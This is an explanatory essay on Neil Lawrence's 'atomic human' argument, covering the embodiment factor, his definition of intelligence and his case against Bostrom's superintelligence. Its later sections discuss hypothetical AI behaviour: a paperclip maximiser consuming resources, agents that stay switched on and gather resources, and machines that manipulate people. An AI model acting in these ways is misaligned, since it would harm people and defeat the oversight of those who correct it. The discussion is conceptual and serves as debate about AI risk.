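# Neil Lawrence's "atomic human" and his case against superintelligence

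## Who Neil Lawrence is and what he means by intelligence

Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge and the author of *The Atomic Human*, a 2024 book for general readers about how human and machine intelligence differ. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence is based on it. Lawrence has worked in the field for more than 25 years and expects it to bring major changes. He also thinks that its two most famous predictions, that machines will surpass human intelligence and that human extinction might follow, rest on a mistake about what intelligence is. He sees a less dramatic danger that already exists: a few companies control fairly simple programs that use enormous stores of personal data.

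### Career and interests

Lawrence took his first degree in mechanical engineering, at Southampton, and his writing reflects this in its many references to engines. He finished a Cambridge doctorate on probabilistic models in 2000, spent a year at Microsoft Research, and then held posts at Sheffield and Manchester. Much of his research concerns Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Ordinary curve-fitting produces a single curve through the data, whereas a Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over all the curves that seem plausible beforehand and gives more weight to those that pass near the observations. The favoured curves lie close together near the data and spread out further away, and the width of the spread measures how uncertain the prediction is. Someone who has spent years on this will tend to ask how uncertain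 any forecast is, and Lawrence asks this of forecasts about AI.

In 2016 he became director of machine learning at Amazon in Cambridge, and in September 2019 he moved to the university chair. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, he had by then worked for five years with Data Science Africa, a group that connects machine learning researchers on the continent, and he valued the work because it made him look at a problem "from end to end". He hosted the podcast *Talking Machines* with Katherine Gorman from 2014 to 2021. He has little patience with hype. In April 2020, when machine learning was contributing little against COVID-19, he said, with an expletive, that the pandemic was showing most claims about AI to be nonsense, but that the technology would be useful one day.

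Lawrence's career has involved industry money throughout. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google has owned since 2014, paid for his Cambridge chair, according to *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, a profile by Queens' College, where he is a fellow. When the University of Cambridge announced the gift in 2018, it promised the holder "full academic freedom". Such chairs are common. Yiran Chen, a professor at Duke University, told Synced (2019) that most donors give a lump sum and the professor receives the income from it. If the Cambridge endowment works the same way, DeepMind has no annual payment to withhold from a professor it disagrees with.

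Lawrence had already criticised Google in May 2016, when he argued in a *Guardian* column that its deal for National Health Service patient data, made through DeepMind, was a bad sign for data-sharing. Three years later Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, welcomed him to the chair and praised his work in computational biology and in developing countries. Lawrence has continued his criticism since, and the gift does not seem to have softened his view of Google. The abstract of a February 2026 lecture in *Neil Lawrence's Talks* (2026) lists the concentration of digital power among the critical risks of AI.

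Trent AI, a London security company, is a more awkward case. Lawrence founded it in 2025 with two former Amazon colleagues, Eno Thereska and Zhenwen Dai, and is its chief scientist. It launched in April 2026 with $13 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). Its product looks for security holes in AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and in the code they write. Cambridge Innovation Capital's *AI-native security agents continuously scan, judge, mitigate and evaluate risk* lists among the backers a member of OpenAI's technical staff and a director at Amazon Web Services, both investing as individuals.

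A company like this benefits when its customers worry about the AI they already run, and Lawrence publicly argues that they should. He also presented the book's central argument to the firm in a talk at a staff offsite in September 2025. But he had been publishing that argument for about ten years before the company existed. He has also disclosed such ties before. His 2015 attack on the data giants ended with a note that he advised CitizenMe, a start-up that promised to give people back control of their data.

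### The basic terms

Lawrence builds his case on quantities of information, measured in bits. A *bit* is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. News of an event that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so news of a one-in-eight event carries three. Claude Shannon worked this out at Bell Labs in the 1940s. As Lawrence (2025) told the Trent staff in *AI and Security*, the measure separates information from its context, which makes a love letter and a share price comparable. For the same reason, a count of bits does not measure what a message is worth to the person who receives it.

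*Bandwidth* is the number of bits a channel can carry in a given time. Engineers measure computing power in *floating-point operations* per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals, which often takes up 64 bits per number. Lawrence divides an entity's computing power by its communication bandwidth and calls the result its embodiment factor, which is very high for people and low for computers.

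The remaining terms come from the debate Lawrence is responding to. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave *superintelligence* its standard meaning, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable.

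In a May 2016 review of the book on his blog, Lawrence gives the definition as outperforming humans in "every intelligent capability that they express". This is a stronger condition than Bostrom's "virtually all", which allows people to stay ahead at a few things. If machines must always lack one human ability, superintelligence is impossible under Lawrence's paraphrase but still possible under Bostrom's definition.

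### Intelligence as energy saved

Lawrence complains in the review that Bostrom never says what intelligence itself is. He defines it as using information to reach decisions that "save energy in pursuit of a given task". He calls this a pocketknife definition, portable and useful for several purposes. By energy he means free energy, the part of a system's energy available to do work. The definition draws on a comparison with the steam engine, a heat engine that turns heat into useful work. An "inference engine" uses information to reduce the work that has to be done.

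The first version of the definition did not mention a task. Two readers, Michael Tetelman and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objected that it was sloppy. Lawrence agreed and added the reference to a task. Without it, a sofa would count as highly intelligent because it uses no energy. With it, the sofa doesn't qualify because it never completes the task.

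Lawrence (2017) gave a fuller statement a year later in *Living Together*, a short paper on mind and machine. He defines the more intelligent of two agents with the same goal and the same information about their surroundings as the one that reaches the goal using less resource, such as energy. His example is fetching a ball kicked over a fence. Normally the intelligent thing is to walk straight to it, since a roundabout route wastes effort. But if the garden belongs to an angry neighbour, it may be smarter to watch for a while first, or to go the long way round under cover, because a row with the neighbour could use more energy than the detour.

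Lawrence doesn't take the example further, but some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the straight walk takes 10 units of energy and the covered route, where the walker can't be seen, takes 15. A confrontation uses another 100, and the neighbour is at home one day in five. Looking over the fence uses 2 units and shows whether he is in.

| Plan | Cost if he is out | Cost if he is in | Average cost |
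|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| Take the covered route | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Look first, then choose | 12 | 17 | 13 |

Looking first is best on average, which fits the definition, because the two units of effort used to get information save more than two units later. But the best choice changes with the context. If the neighbour has gone away for the summer and the child knows it, looking is a waste and the straight walk is best. If he is always at home, the covered route is best. The straight walk can therefore be the most intelligent choice in one garden and the least intelligent in another, even though the steps are the same.

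This is why Lawrence treats intelligence as a property of an action in a context. In the paper he does call any entity that can act towards goals on the basis of information "an intelligence", but he grades what the entity does, given a goal and a situation. The grading also depends on prediction, because the child has to choose before knowing how the neighbour will react. Lawrence concedes that picking the most intelligent action in advance can be very hard, even though the definition is simple. In the book he accuses Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil of confusing "the intelligence of a decision with the notion of an intelligent entity".

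The definition is useful because it is measurable in principle, applies equally to an amoeba and a data centre, and stops people treating intelligence as something a machine could simply have more of. But it does not rule out superintelligence by itself, because it still allows results to be combined across tasks. If a machine could reach almost any goal, in almost any setting, with fewer resources than a person would need, each of its actions would be more intelligent than the human alternative by Lawrence's own test, and it would be fair to call the machine more intelligent. Lawrence needs separate arguments about whether such a machine can exist.

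The definition also has a gap. It compares agents that both reach the goal, but on the hardest problems the important difference is often that one agent succeeds and the other never does. A mathematician who proves a theorem after ten years has surely done something more intelligent than a colleague who gave up within a day, despite using far more energy. One could fix this by treating failure as infinite energy use, but then the measure would depend mostly on whether an agent succeeds, and energy would only rank those that do.

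Lawrence is now more tentative about the definition. In a January 2026 blog post, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, he wrote that "to the extent that intelligence can be defined" the definition would have to involve time and information as well as energy. He described this as an intuition.

### From newspaper columns to a book

Lawrence's worry about data came first. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (2015), which the *Guardian* ran in a shorter version that March, he compared companies that accumulate data with the medieval Genoese bank that accumulated capital and came to govern territory. He wrote that he feared people with privileged access to data more than he feared machines. His June 2015 column, *How to prevent creeping artificial intelligence becoming creepy*, described successful AI as arriving almost unnoticed, and by December he was using the name System Zero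 for data-driven algorithms that steer people below their conscious notice. His 2016 review of Bostrom added the embodiment factor. The 2017 paper combined this with his worry about data and concluded that people should fear the non-sentient intelligence already influencing them, not sentient intelligence. In *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap* (2019), a talk from his last months at Amazon, he said that engineers had learned to emulate intelligence without understanding it, and that one difference between natural and artificial intelligence might never go away. The book followed in 2024, and he has since looked for a mathematical basis for it. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) calls the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion, and introduces a mathematical model of a system sealed off from every outside observer. He hopes limits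 on intelligence might one day follow from the model, but warns readers to expect "clumsy mathematical errors". In *The Inaccessible Game*, a talk in Rome in June 2026, he presented the model as an attempt to formalise an intuitive idea from the book. *Information and Intelligence*, a talk at Pembroke College that October, opened with perpetual motion again.

Lawrence had made his main claims by 2017, before the public had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. He has added to them since and has withdrawn very little. People still come to him for reassurance. In September 2026 the Health Foundation, a British charity, had him as the guest on a podcast episode, *Should we worry about AI in health care?*, after what the charity called "a slew of doomsday headlines".

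Allen Lane, part of Penguin, published *The Atomic Human* in Britain on 6 June 2024 with the subtitle *Understanding Ourselves in the Age of AI*. PublicAffairs published it in the United States and Canada on 3 September with the subtitle *What Makes Us Unique in the Age of AI*. The title refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who held that matter can be divided only until one reaches a piece that cannot be cut, an atom. Lawrence suggests that machines are slicing away at human abilities in the same way and will reach a core they cannot replace.

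Readers who want that argument in numbered steps will find the book frustrating, because it moves between stories about James Watt's steam engines, gunners in the Second World War, the Apollo landings, Hemingway and the sort of car Lawrence's mother drives. Brian Clegg, reviewing it for *Popular Science*, gave it four stars out of five but disliked the narrative style and brought up James Joyce. Lawrence replied on the book's web page that he was unsure whether this was a compliment, and that the mixture was deliberate. He argues there that popular science books usually tell readers how a thing works and what will happen next, which suits a settled subject such as how stars form. AI, in his view, is so bound up with human life that nobody can say how it will turn out, so he wrote for people with no technical training and wanted them to feel confident enough to join the argument. This approach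 makes the book's claims hard to check. The 2017 paper is much easier to test, since it defines its terms and prints its one formula with the numbers that go into it.

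## How limited communication shapes human intelligence

Lawrence's embodiment factor is a single division:

embodiment factor = compute power ÷ communication bandwidth

An entity with a high factor computes far more than it can communicate. Lawrence calls such an intelligence embodied, or locked in, because almost all of its thinking stays inside one body. An entity with no outward channel would be like a tree that falls with nobody there to hear it. If an entity could share everything it computed, it would hardly be separate from whatever it shared with, and Lawrence suggests thinking of it as a mere sensor.

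### The numbers behind the ratio

Lawrence uses figures of 10 gigaflops (10¹⁰ operations a second) and a network link of one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second for a 2017 desktop computer, which means it does ten operations for every bit it can send. For a person he uses one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) and 100 bits a second, so the brain does 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, operations per bit.

The figure for human bandwidth is reasonably solid. Lawrence cites a published estimate of 60 bits a second for talking or reading and rounds it up to 100 in his table. The exaflop figure for the brain's computation is much less certain, and Lawrence printed it with a question mark. It comes from *The Cat Is out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2009), which estimated what a full simulation of the brain would need. Nobody understands the brain well enough to say which of its activity counts as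 calculation. A year earlier, in his review of Bostrom, Lawrence had assumed a petaflop (10¹⁵) and arrived at a factor of 10¹³. His later factor is a thousand times larger entirely because he changed that guess. A Gresham College lecture gives an intermediate estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, calculated by multiplying a quadrillion connections between nerve cells by about ten bits a second for each.

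*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, gives an even lower estimate of human output, about 10 bits a second across tasks such as typing and solving puzzles. That would make the embodiment factor ten times larger. Part of the disagreement is about how to count. Lawrence's talks use Claude Shannon's estimate of 12 bits for an average English word, which gives a little over 30 bits a second for someone speaking 160 words a minute. But that estimate ignores how earlier words help a listener predict the next one. Accounting for this lowers the information in each word to around five or six bits and the rate of speech to about 15 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's figure.

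### One second of thought

In his talks Lawrence turns the ratio into a length of time, starting from the story of Jean-Dominique Bauby. A stroke in 1995 left Bauby, the editor-in-chief of French *Elle*, able to move only his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking to choose letters, at about two minutes a word. That is six bits a minute, compared with 2,000 for a speaker and 60 billion for a networked computer. At the start of *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence converts these rates into monthly salaries of $6, $2,000 and $60 billion. Bauby looks extremely poor compared with the speaker, but both look extremely poor compared with the computer. Lawrence concludes that everyone lives in a milder form of Bauby's condition.

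Lawrence then asks how long each would need to communicate one second's worth of computation. His slides give 20 minutes for the machine, 5 billion years for the speaker and 15 trillion years for Bauby. He showed these figures at a Cambridge college in *Mind and Machine Intelligence* (2021), and again to the Bedford Skeptics in July 2026.

The figures in the slides can't all be right. A speaker is about 330 times faster than Bauby, so Bauby should need about 330 times as long, but in the slides he needs 3,000 times as long. In *R255*, the notes for a Cambridge course on stories about AI, Lawrence puts the brain at 16 billion billion calculations a second and says that a person would need 15 billion years to communicate one second's worth. This works if each calculation counts as one bit, since 1.6 × 10¹⁹ bits at 2,000 bits a minute take 8 × 10¹⁵ minutes, which is 15 billion years. The same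 sum for Bauby gives 5 trillion years, so somebody seems to have swapped the 5 and the 15 when making the table. The machine's 20 minutes is wrong too, since 100 billion calculations at 60 billion bits a minute take under two minutes. In the text of the notes, Lawrence correctly gives "a couple of minutes".

There is a bigger slip behind the 16 billion billion. Lawrence says that simulating a brain would take a computer like the one the Met Office, Britain's weather service, installed in Exeter. That machine does 16,000 trillion calculations a second according to Computer Weekly's *Met Office supercomputer to increase weather forecast accuracy*, and more than 14,000 trillion according to the Met Office's *Our supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting*. Either way it is about a thousandth of the speed in his notes. Here is the same conversion, at one bit per operation, for each version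 of the brain:

| Assumed brain | Operations a second | Factor at 100 bits/s | Time to speak one second of it | Time to blink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence's 2016 guess | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 1 million years | 320 million years |
| Met Office machine as built | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 13 million years | 4.4 billion years |
| Lawrence's 2017 estimate | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 1 billion years | 320 billion years |
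| Speed in the course notes | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 15 billion years | 5 trillion years |

The slides list the brain at 10¹⁸, the third row, so even with the digits in the right order, the times correspond to a different estimate of the brain. Lawrence would do better to drop the years, since the gap remains without them. The lowest brain estimate here, combined with his most generous speaking rate, still gives a factor a trillion times that of the desktop. He leaves out gesture and facial expression, but they could hardly make up a difference of that size.

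The meaning of the gap is less clear. Much of the brain's computation goes into keeping the body upright or turning light into a picture of the room, and nobody would want to communicate that even if they could. In an Oxford lecture, Lawrence (2023) conceded that people have no access to most of their own computation, and added that computers don't either. The gap is therefore an upper limit on how much thought is locked in, and the real amount could be far smaller.

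Lawrence's description of the computer is out of date. He compares the brain to a Formula One engine on bicycle wheels, and the computer to a go-kart, with a small engine and wheels to match. But Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies adopted widely in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which matches his 2016 guess for the entire brain. It also exchanges data with neighbouring chips at about 7 × 10¹² bits a second, so its ratio of computation to communication is still only about 140.

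For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model does roughly two operations for every parameter it uses, parameters being the adjustable numbers that make up the network. With 100 billion parameters in use, that is 200 billion operations for perhaps ten bits of text, a ratio of computation to communication of about 2 × 10¹⁰. By Lawrence's formula, a chatbot that communicates in sentences, or an AI agent that coordinates with others by writing messages, is far more locked in than a desktop computer, though less so than a person. Unlike people, however, machines can get around this bottleneck, because copies of a network can pool what they have learned by averaging their parameters. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Geoffrey Hinton writes that this makes them millions of times better than people at sharing knowledge, which he sees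 as a reason for alarm.

### From a narrow channel to other minds

Lawrence argues that such a narrow channel shapes how people think. If intelligence means reaching a goal with fewer resources, and bandwidth is the scarce resource, then an intelligent speaker chooses words carefully. Choosing them well requires predicting what the listener already knows and how they will react, so each person needs a model of the others. People can't all consult one shared model of the world, because nobody has the bandwidth to download it. In the 2017 paper, Lawrence compares these private models to plays. Each person has their own playwright, their friends and enemies appear as characters, and conversation is largely a way of getting the plots to agree.

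Anyone planning an awkward conversation has to predict what they will say themselves, which requires a self-model. This model has to be simplified, because a complete one would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Lawrence also thinks it has to represent itself as being in charge, since a planner who answered every "what if?" with "it depends on the circumstances" would be useless. He suggests that this self-model may be part of what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, the slow, conscious thinking that seems to control the fast, unconscious System 1.

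His best example is a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him over dinner. Willimon asked Lawrence to imagine coming home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows. Hardly any information has passed between them, because they both already knew everything else. Lawrence compares the exchange to a parity check, a single bit that engineers add to a message so that the receiver can tell whether it arrived intact.

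The six-word story often credited to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", works the same way. At 12 bits a word, it contains 72 bits. That is enough to pick one possibility out of about 5 × 10²¹ but not to describe a family's grief, which readers fill in from their own experience. In the course notes, Lawrence adds that social roles also save bandwidth, because a boss who acts as bosses usually do needs less explaining. How much of the private play people let others see depends on trust. Because people are used to inferring a lot from little information, they also see motives in their cars and patterns in statistics that aren't there.

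Lawrence's speaking rates come from measurement and his figure for the brain's computing power is an estimate, but the rest of his account is argument. In the abstract of his 2017 paper, he wrote that he was speculating about the role of embodiment factors in intelligence and consciousness. He introduced his boldest suggestion, that consciousness exists only because people can't transmit their mental states directly, with "It could even be argued". In the book, he called the limit on communication the constraint that "defines who we are", though he had found no new evidence to justify the more confident tone.

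Other animals are a problem for the argument. A dog's brain computes far more than the dog can communicate by barking, so dogs are locked in too, quite possibly more than people are. Lawrence accepts that other mammals share the constraint to some degree. But the most obvious difference between people and dogs is language, which widened the channel. He could answer that a narrow channel produces elaborate models of other minds only in animals that already have large brains and a lot to gain from cooperating. That seems plausible, but it makes limited bandwidth only one of several causes.

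Conflicts of interest might explain as much of human social intelligence as slow speech does. People would still need to model each other if they had unlimited bandwidth, because someone with a motive to deceive can do so at any speed. Lawrence half recognises this when he borrows the image of the conscious mind as a press secretary, putting the best face on selfish motives. Bauby's case can't distinguish between the two explanations. Lawrence says that having so few words led Bauby to put more thought into each, which sounds right, but Bauby had spent 43 years learning about other people before he lost his voice.

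### The part that machines can't cut away

The atomic human is the core that machines can't replace. Lawrence told the University of Cambridge (2024) that this core lies "around our vulnerabilities and our limitations, not our capabilities". In a *New Scientist* interview that he quotes on the book's web page, he said people know that they will die, that those close to them can die, and that they can be betrayed or lose their reputations. He said computers can't experience any of this, and that machines will never be able to emulate human abilities because those abilities depend on such limits.

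The link to bandwidth appears to be trust, although Lawrence doesn't make the connection very precise. People can't inspect each other's thoughts, so they have to judge whether to trust someone by other signs, and one of the best is what that person stands to lose. A promise from someone with a reputation is easier to trust because breaking it would hurt them.

Clegg suggested in his review that the "god of the gaps" would have been a better image than the atom. The phrase describes a belief in God that depends on what science hasn't explained, and so shrinks with each discovery. He offered it only as an analogy, but it raises a serious objection. If the human core is just what machines can't do yet, every new model makes it smaller, and its defenders will keep redefining it as whatever is left.

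Lawrence wrote in his course notes that a computer cannot grasp the depth of the baby-shoes story because it cannot model the human complexity behind it. Current chatbots can explain why the shoes were never worn and what the seller may be feeling. One can still deny that they understand the story, but the argument has then shifted from what a machine can do to its inner life.

Lawrence's best reply is the one he gave the University of Cambridge, in which he locates the human core in our limits rather than in abilities that machines lack. A machine could learn to do every human job and write every condolence letter better than people do, and it would still have no mother to lose. A more capable model couldn't refute this version of the thesis, but only because this version is no longer about performance. It gives people a reason to want a letter from someone who has been bereaved, and a judge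 who can be disgraced, but it can't show that a machine would write a worse letter or reach a worse verdict. The *New Scientist* answer goes further and predicts that machines will never match abilities that depend on vulnerability. A future model could prove that prediction wrong, as it could any other claim about what machines can't do.

Lawrence does not always separate the two claims. In the Oxford lecture, he said that machines can never replace people and should never be allowed to. The prohibition would be unnecessary if replacement were impossible in every sense. But an employer can give a person's job to a machine even when something valuable is lost, so the prohibition is the claim that matters in practice.

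Lewis (2024), in *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, thinks that defining people by their limits is demeaning, because breaking free of those limits is what makes them human. People had no wings, for example, so they built aircraft. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Lawrence also told Cambridge that humanity is about how people overcome their limitations. Lewis's more pointed objection is that AI is starting to solve the bandwidth problem, but it does so only in part. A program can summarise a million documents, but people still take in the summary at reading speed, and the program selects what to leave out. Lawrence made this point at Oxford a year before Lewis's review, when he described a wide channel between data and machine feeding a narrow one between machine and person.

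### Machines that communicate like people

Language models, which Lawrence calls human-analogue machines (HAMs), changed what can pass through that narrow channel. In his slides he presents them alongside the MONIAC, a 1949 device that modelled the British economy with flowing water. The water moved through the tanks enough like money to be useful, and a language model can likewise stand in for a human speaker without being one. In other slides he uses the phrase "convergent evolution", the biologist's term for unrelated species developing similar features, such as the wings of birds and bats.

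These machines have absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, which Lawrence says reduces ambiguity. In his example of robot planning, someone who asks a household robot to tidy up because their mother is coming has said very little about what to do, but a model trained on writing about mothers and visits can fill in much of the rest. The request still contains few bits, but the machine now has a good part of the shared background that lets people communicate with so few. In 2017 Lawrence wanted machines that could take their place as characters in people's mental plays, and a chatbot does this easily.

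Lawrence thinks machines lack a stake in the outcome. According to Founders at the University of Cambridge's *Community Insights*, he told a group of entrepreneurs that machines are integrated with one another but isolated from the world, and that the reverse is true of people. In *&lt;The Atomic Human&gt; by Neil Lawrence*, the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho concludes that because such machines do not share human embodiment, they will not weigh the consequences of a decision as a person would. People may still hand decisions over to them, because they can't help imagining a person behind the words.

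Lawrence sees a danger in this beyond System Zero's unnoticed steering of people. A machine that understands people well enough to adapt to them may also be able to manipulate them. In a passage of the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, he asks how anyone would prevent this. His own theory explains why it would be hard, because people learned to read a great deal into a few words when everyone who spoke to them was human.

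## Why he rejects superintelligence and extinction scenarios

Lawrence set out most of his case against superintelligence in May 2016, in his review of Bostrom's book. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, then invited Lawrence to give a seminar on it. He has repeated these points in talks and interviews since, and his language has become blunter. In 2016 he found many of Bostrom's arguments "distractingly irrelevant", and by 2024 he was calling AGI nonsense.

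### The artificial general vehicle

Lawrence asks people to imagine an artificial general vehicle, the right one for every journey. No such thing exists, he told Monocle, because nothing suits both a trip to the end of the road and a trip to New York. He expanded on the analogy in *AGI*, a 2024 podcast episode with John Koetsier. A bicycle is best for someone who wants exercise on the way to work. The SR-71, a spy plane fast enough to outrun missiles, was best for photographing the Soviet Union. Nobody can build a vehicle with the strengths of both, because those strengths conflict. A vehicle that carries more is heavier and less aerodynamic, so it is slower. Lawrence thinks minds face similar conflicts. A planner may beat an improviser when a job goes as expected and lose when it doesn't, and nobody knows in advance which will happen.

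In the review he called this a Pareto front, an engineering term. A design is on the front if any improvement in one respect would make it worse in another. His main example was emotional intelligence. If people read each other well because they can exchange so little information, a machine with a fast connection might not match them unless its engineers slowed the connection down. In that case, the machine could never beat people at everything.

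But a Pareto front depends on the technology. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg at 130 km/h or 500 kg at 150, so its owner has to choose between load and speed. A van with a better engine might carry 1,000 kg at 160, which beats the old van on both, even though its owner still has to choose. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through a birth canal. A data centre can draw a million times as much power, so it may far outperform people on both sides of a trade-off while still facing trade-offs of its own. It can also run a planner and an improviser side by side and use whichever suits the job.

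Lawrence also told Koetsier that wanting AGI is like wanting a faster horse, and that horses do much more than carry people. They build the confidence of disabled children, for instance. Lorries don't do that, but engines still took over nearly all the work horses used to do.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" leaves room for exceptions like these, and his defenders' argument requires superiority in even fewer domains. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answers a similar objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bensinger points out that Bostrom treats the single scale as a simplification and allows for a profile of many abilities. The abilities that matter are the ones that bring power, and Bostrom's examples include strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. A machine far ahead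 in those could be dangerous even if it were bad at other things, such as painting.

The two sides agree more about measuring intelligence than Lawrence suggests. He calls the idea of a single scale of intelligence dangerous and traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman and the eugenics of Francis Galton. But Bostrom wrote that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and Bensinger sees no obvious reason to expect a general factor like Spearman's in machines.

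The remaining complaint is that nobody can define AGI properly. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) doubted that the concept was well defined but was "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI. In a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise couldn't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but he could think of things an AI might do that would convince him. Lawrence ought to have some sympathy with this view. In *Skin in the game*, a podcast episode that the investment firm Hg released at the end of 2025, he quoted the judge who couldn't define obscenity but knew it when he saw it, and said that many human concepts work that way.

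Researchers can also define superintelligence without a scale of intelligence. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers define it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A large team of AI agents might meet this definition even if none of them were a genius.

### How far ahead anything can see

Choosing well depends on predicting what will happen, and Lawrence thinks prediction has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. In his 2017 paper, he starts from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, so it could calculate the whole future. This would require a perfect model, complete data and enough computing power. Laplace knew that nobody could have all three. He described this intellect in an essay on probability,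 which he saw as the way to cope without such an intellect.

Small errors are the main problem, because they grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If it starts at *e* and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*, then

usable days = log₂(*E* ÷ *e*)

If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by log₂(1,000), or about ten days, and measuring a million times more accurately extends it by about twenty. Extending it by a year would require improving accuracy by a factor of 2³⁶⁵, a number with 110 digits. Real errors don't double at such a regular rate, but wherever they grow exponentially, even huge improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little.

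Lawrence compares self-improving AI to machine tools. Engineers used tools to make more precise tools, and used those to make even better ones, until the tools were far more precise than any human hand. Eventually the engineers reached physical limits. He expects AI's self-improvement to level off in the same way.

Lawrence doesn't say how high the limit is, and he concedes much of what Bostrom needs for his argument. He wrote in the review that Bostrom puts the levelling-off point far above present human intelligence, and added "I tend to agree". He doubted only that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom claims.

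A limit on forecasting also doesn't limit power to the same degree. Ten extra days of foresight would give a general or a trader a large advantage over opponents who lacked them. People who can keep correcting their course don't need to see far ahead, which is why a driver can cross a country without predicting the traffic. Some valuable work, such as finding a flaw in a program, involves hardly any forecasting.

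Speed alone might be enough of an advantage. MIRI calculates that AI scientists thinking a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of work in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Bensinger concedes that physical experiments could slow them down. If a discovery needs a particle accelerator, even a very fast thinker has to wait for someone to build it.

Lawrence also cites uncertainty as a reason to doubt forecasts about AI. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that people would reach the moon, but he thought they would be fired there from an enormous gun. Lawrence concludes that if we prepare in detail for AI thirty years ahead, we will probably prepare for the wrong thing. This is a fair warning about details, but Verne was right about the moon, and not knowing how a technology will develop also makes it harder to rule out a disaster.

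On the Hg podcast, Lawrence said that predicting what will happen is "a fool's game", but predicting what won't happen is not. His examples were safe predictions that human attention will stay limited and that people will stay interested in other people. The claim that no machine will ever surpass people in nearly everything is a much riskier prediction, and his doubts about long-range prediction apply to it too.

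### Crude goals and suspended judgment

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can never be absolutely certain that it has made them, so it keeps using up the world's resources to make sure. Lawrence calls this kind of machine a "savant idiot", a supposed genius that does one thing very stupidly. He argues that even the simplest human balances conflicting goals, so a machine with one crude goal would be worse than people in an important respect and wouldn't count as a superintelligence. He regards values as part of intelligence, because they restrain extreme behaviour in a world that nobody can predict.

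He also thinks Bostrom has the effect of uncertainty backwards. The ancient sceptic Aenesidemus advised people in doubt to suspend judgment and do nothing. Lawrence says the same advice follows from stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of acting on noisy information. An agent should wait while useful data are still coming in, and act when the loss from further delay would outweigh the value of the data.

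In the mathematics, however, using resources counts against an agent only if its goal includes saving them. Suppose an AI is 99.9999% sure that it has made its million paperclips, and that it could cut the remaining doubt by 90% by using another power station's worth of electricity. An agent that wants to save energy will stop, but one that cares only about the paperclips will carry on. By Lawrence's definition of intelligence, the second agent would be stupid, but it would still carry on. Bostrom fears that designers will leave something people care about out of the goal.

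Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of ability can go with almost any final goal. In his review, Lawrence recommends a sceptical talk by Cegłowski. MIRI's reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, gives the example of a corporation, which has the simple aim of maximising its value but needs very complicated planning to pursue it. An AI could also understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

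Bostrom's other principle is instrumental convergence. An agent will usually achieve more, whatever its goal, if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. This makes suspended judgment less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that hasn't yet decided what to do still has a reason to collect resources.

Lawrence is more convincing when he says that real systems don't have final goals of this sort. Engineers train a machine learning system with an objective function, a score for how well it does a particular task, and in the review he warned against confusing this function with a final goal. Language models fit his argument, because companies train them to predict text and then to do well at many different tasks, and nobody writes a single purpose into them. The paperclip maker is a poor description of these models, but we can't infer from this what they will do when a task and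 a rule conflict.

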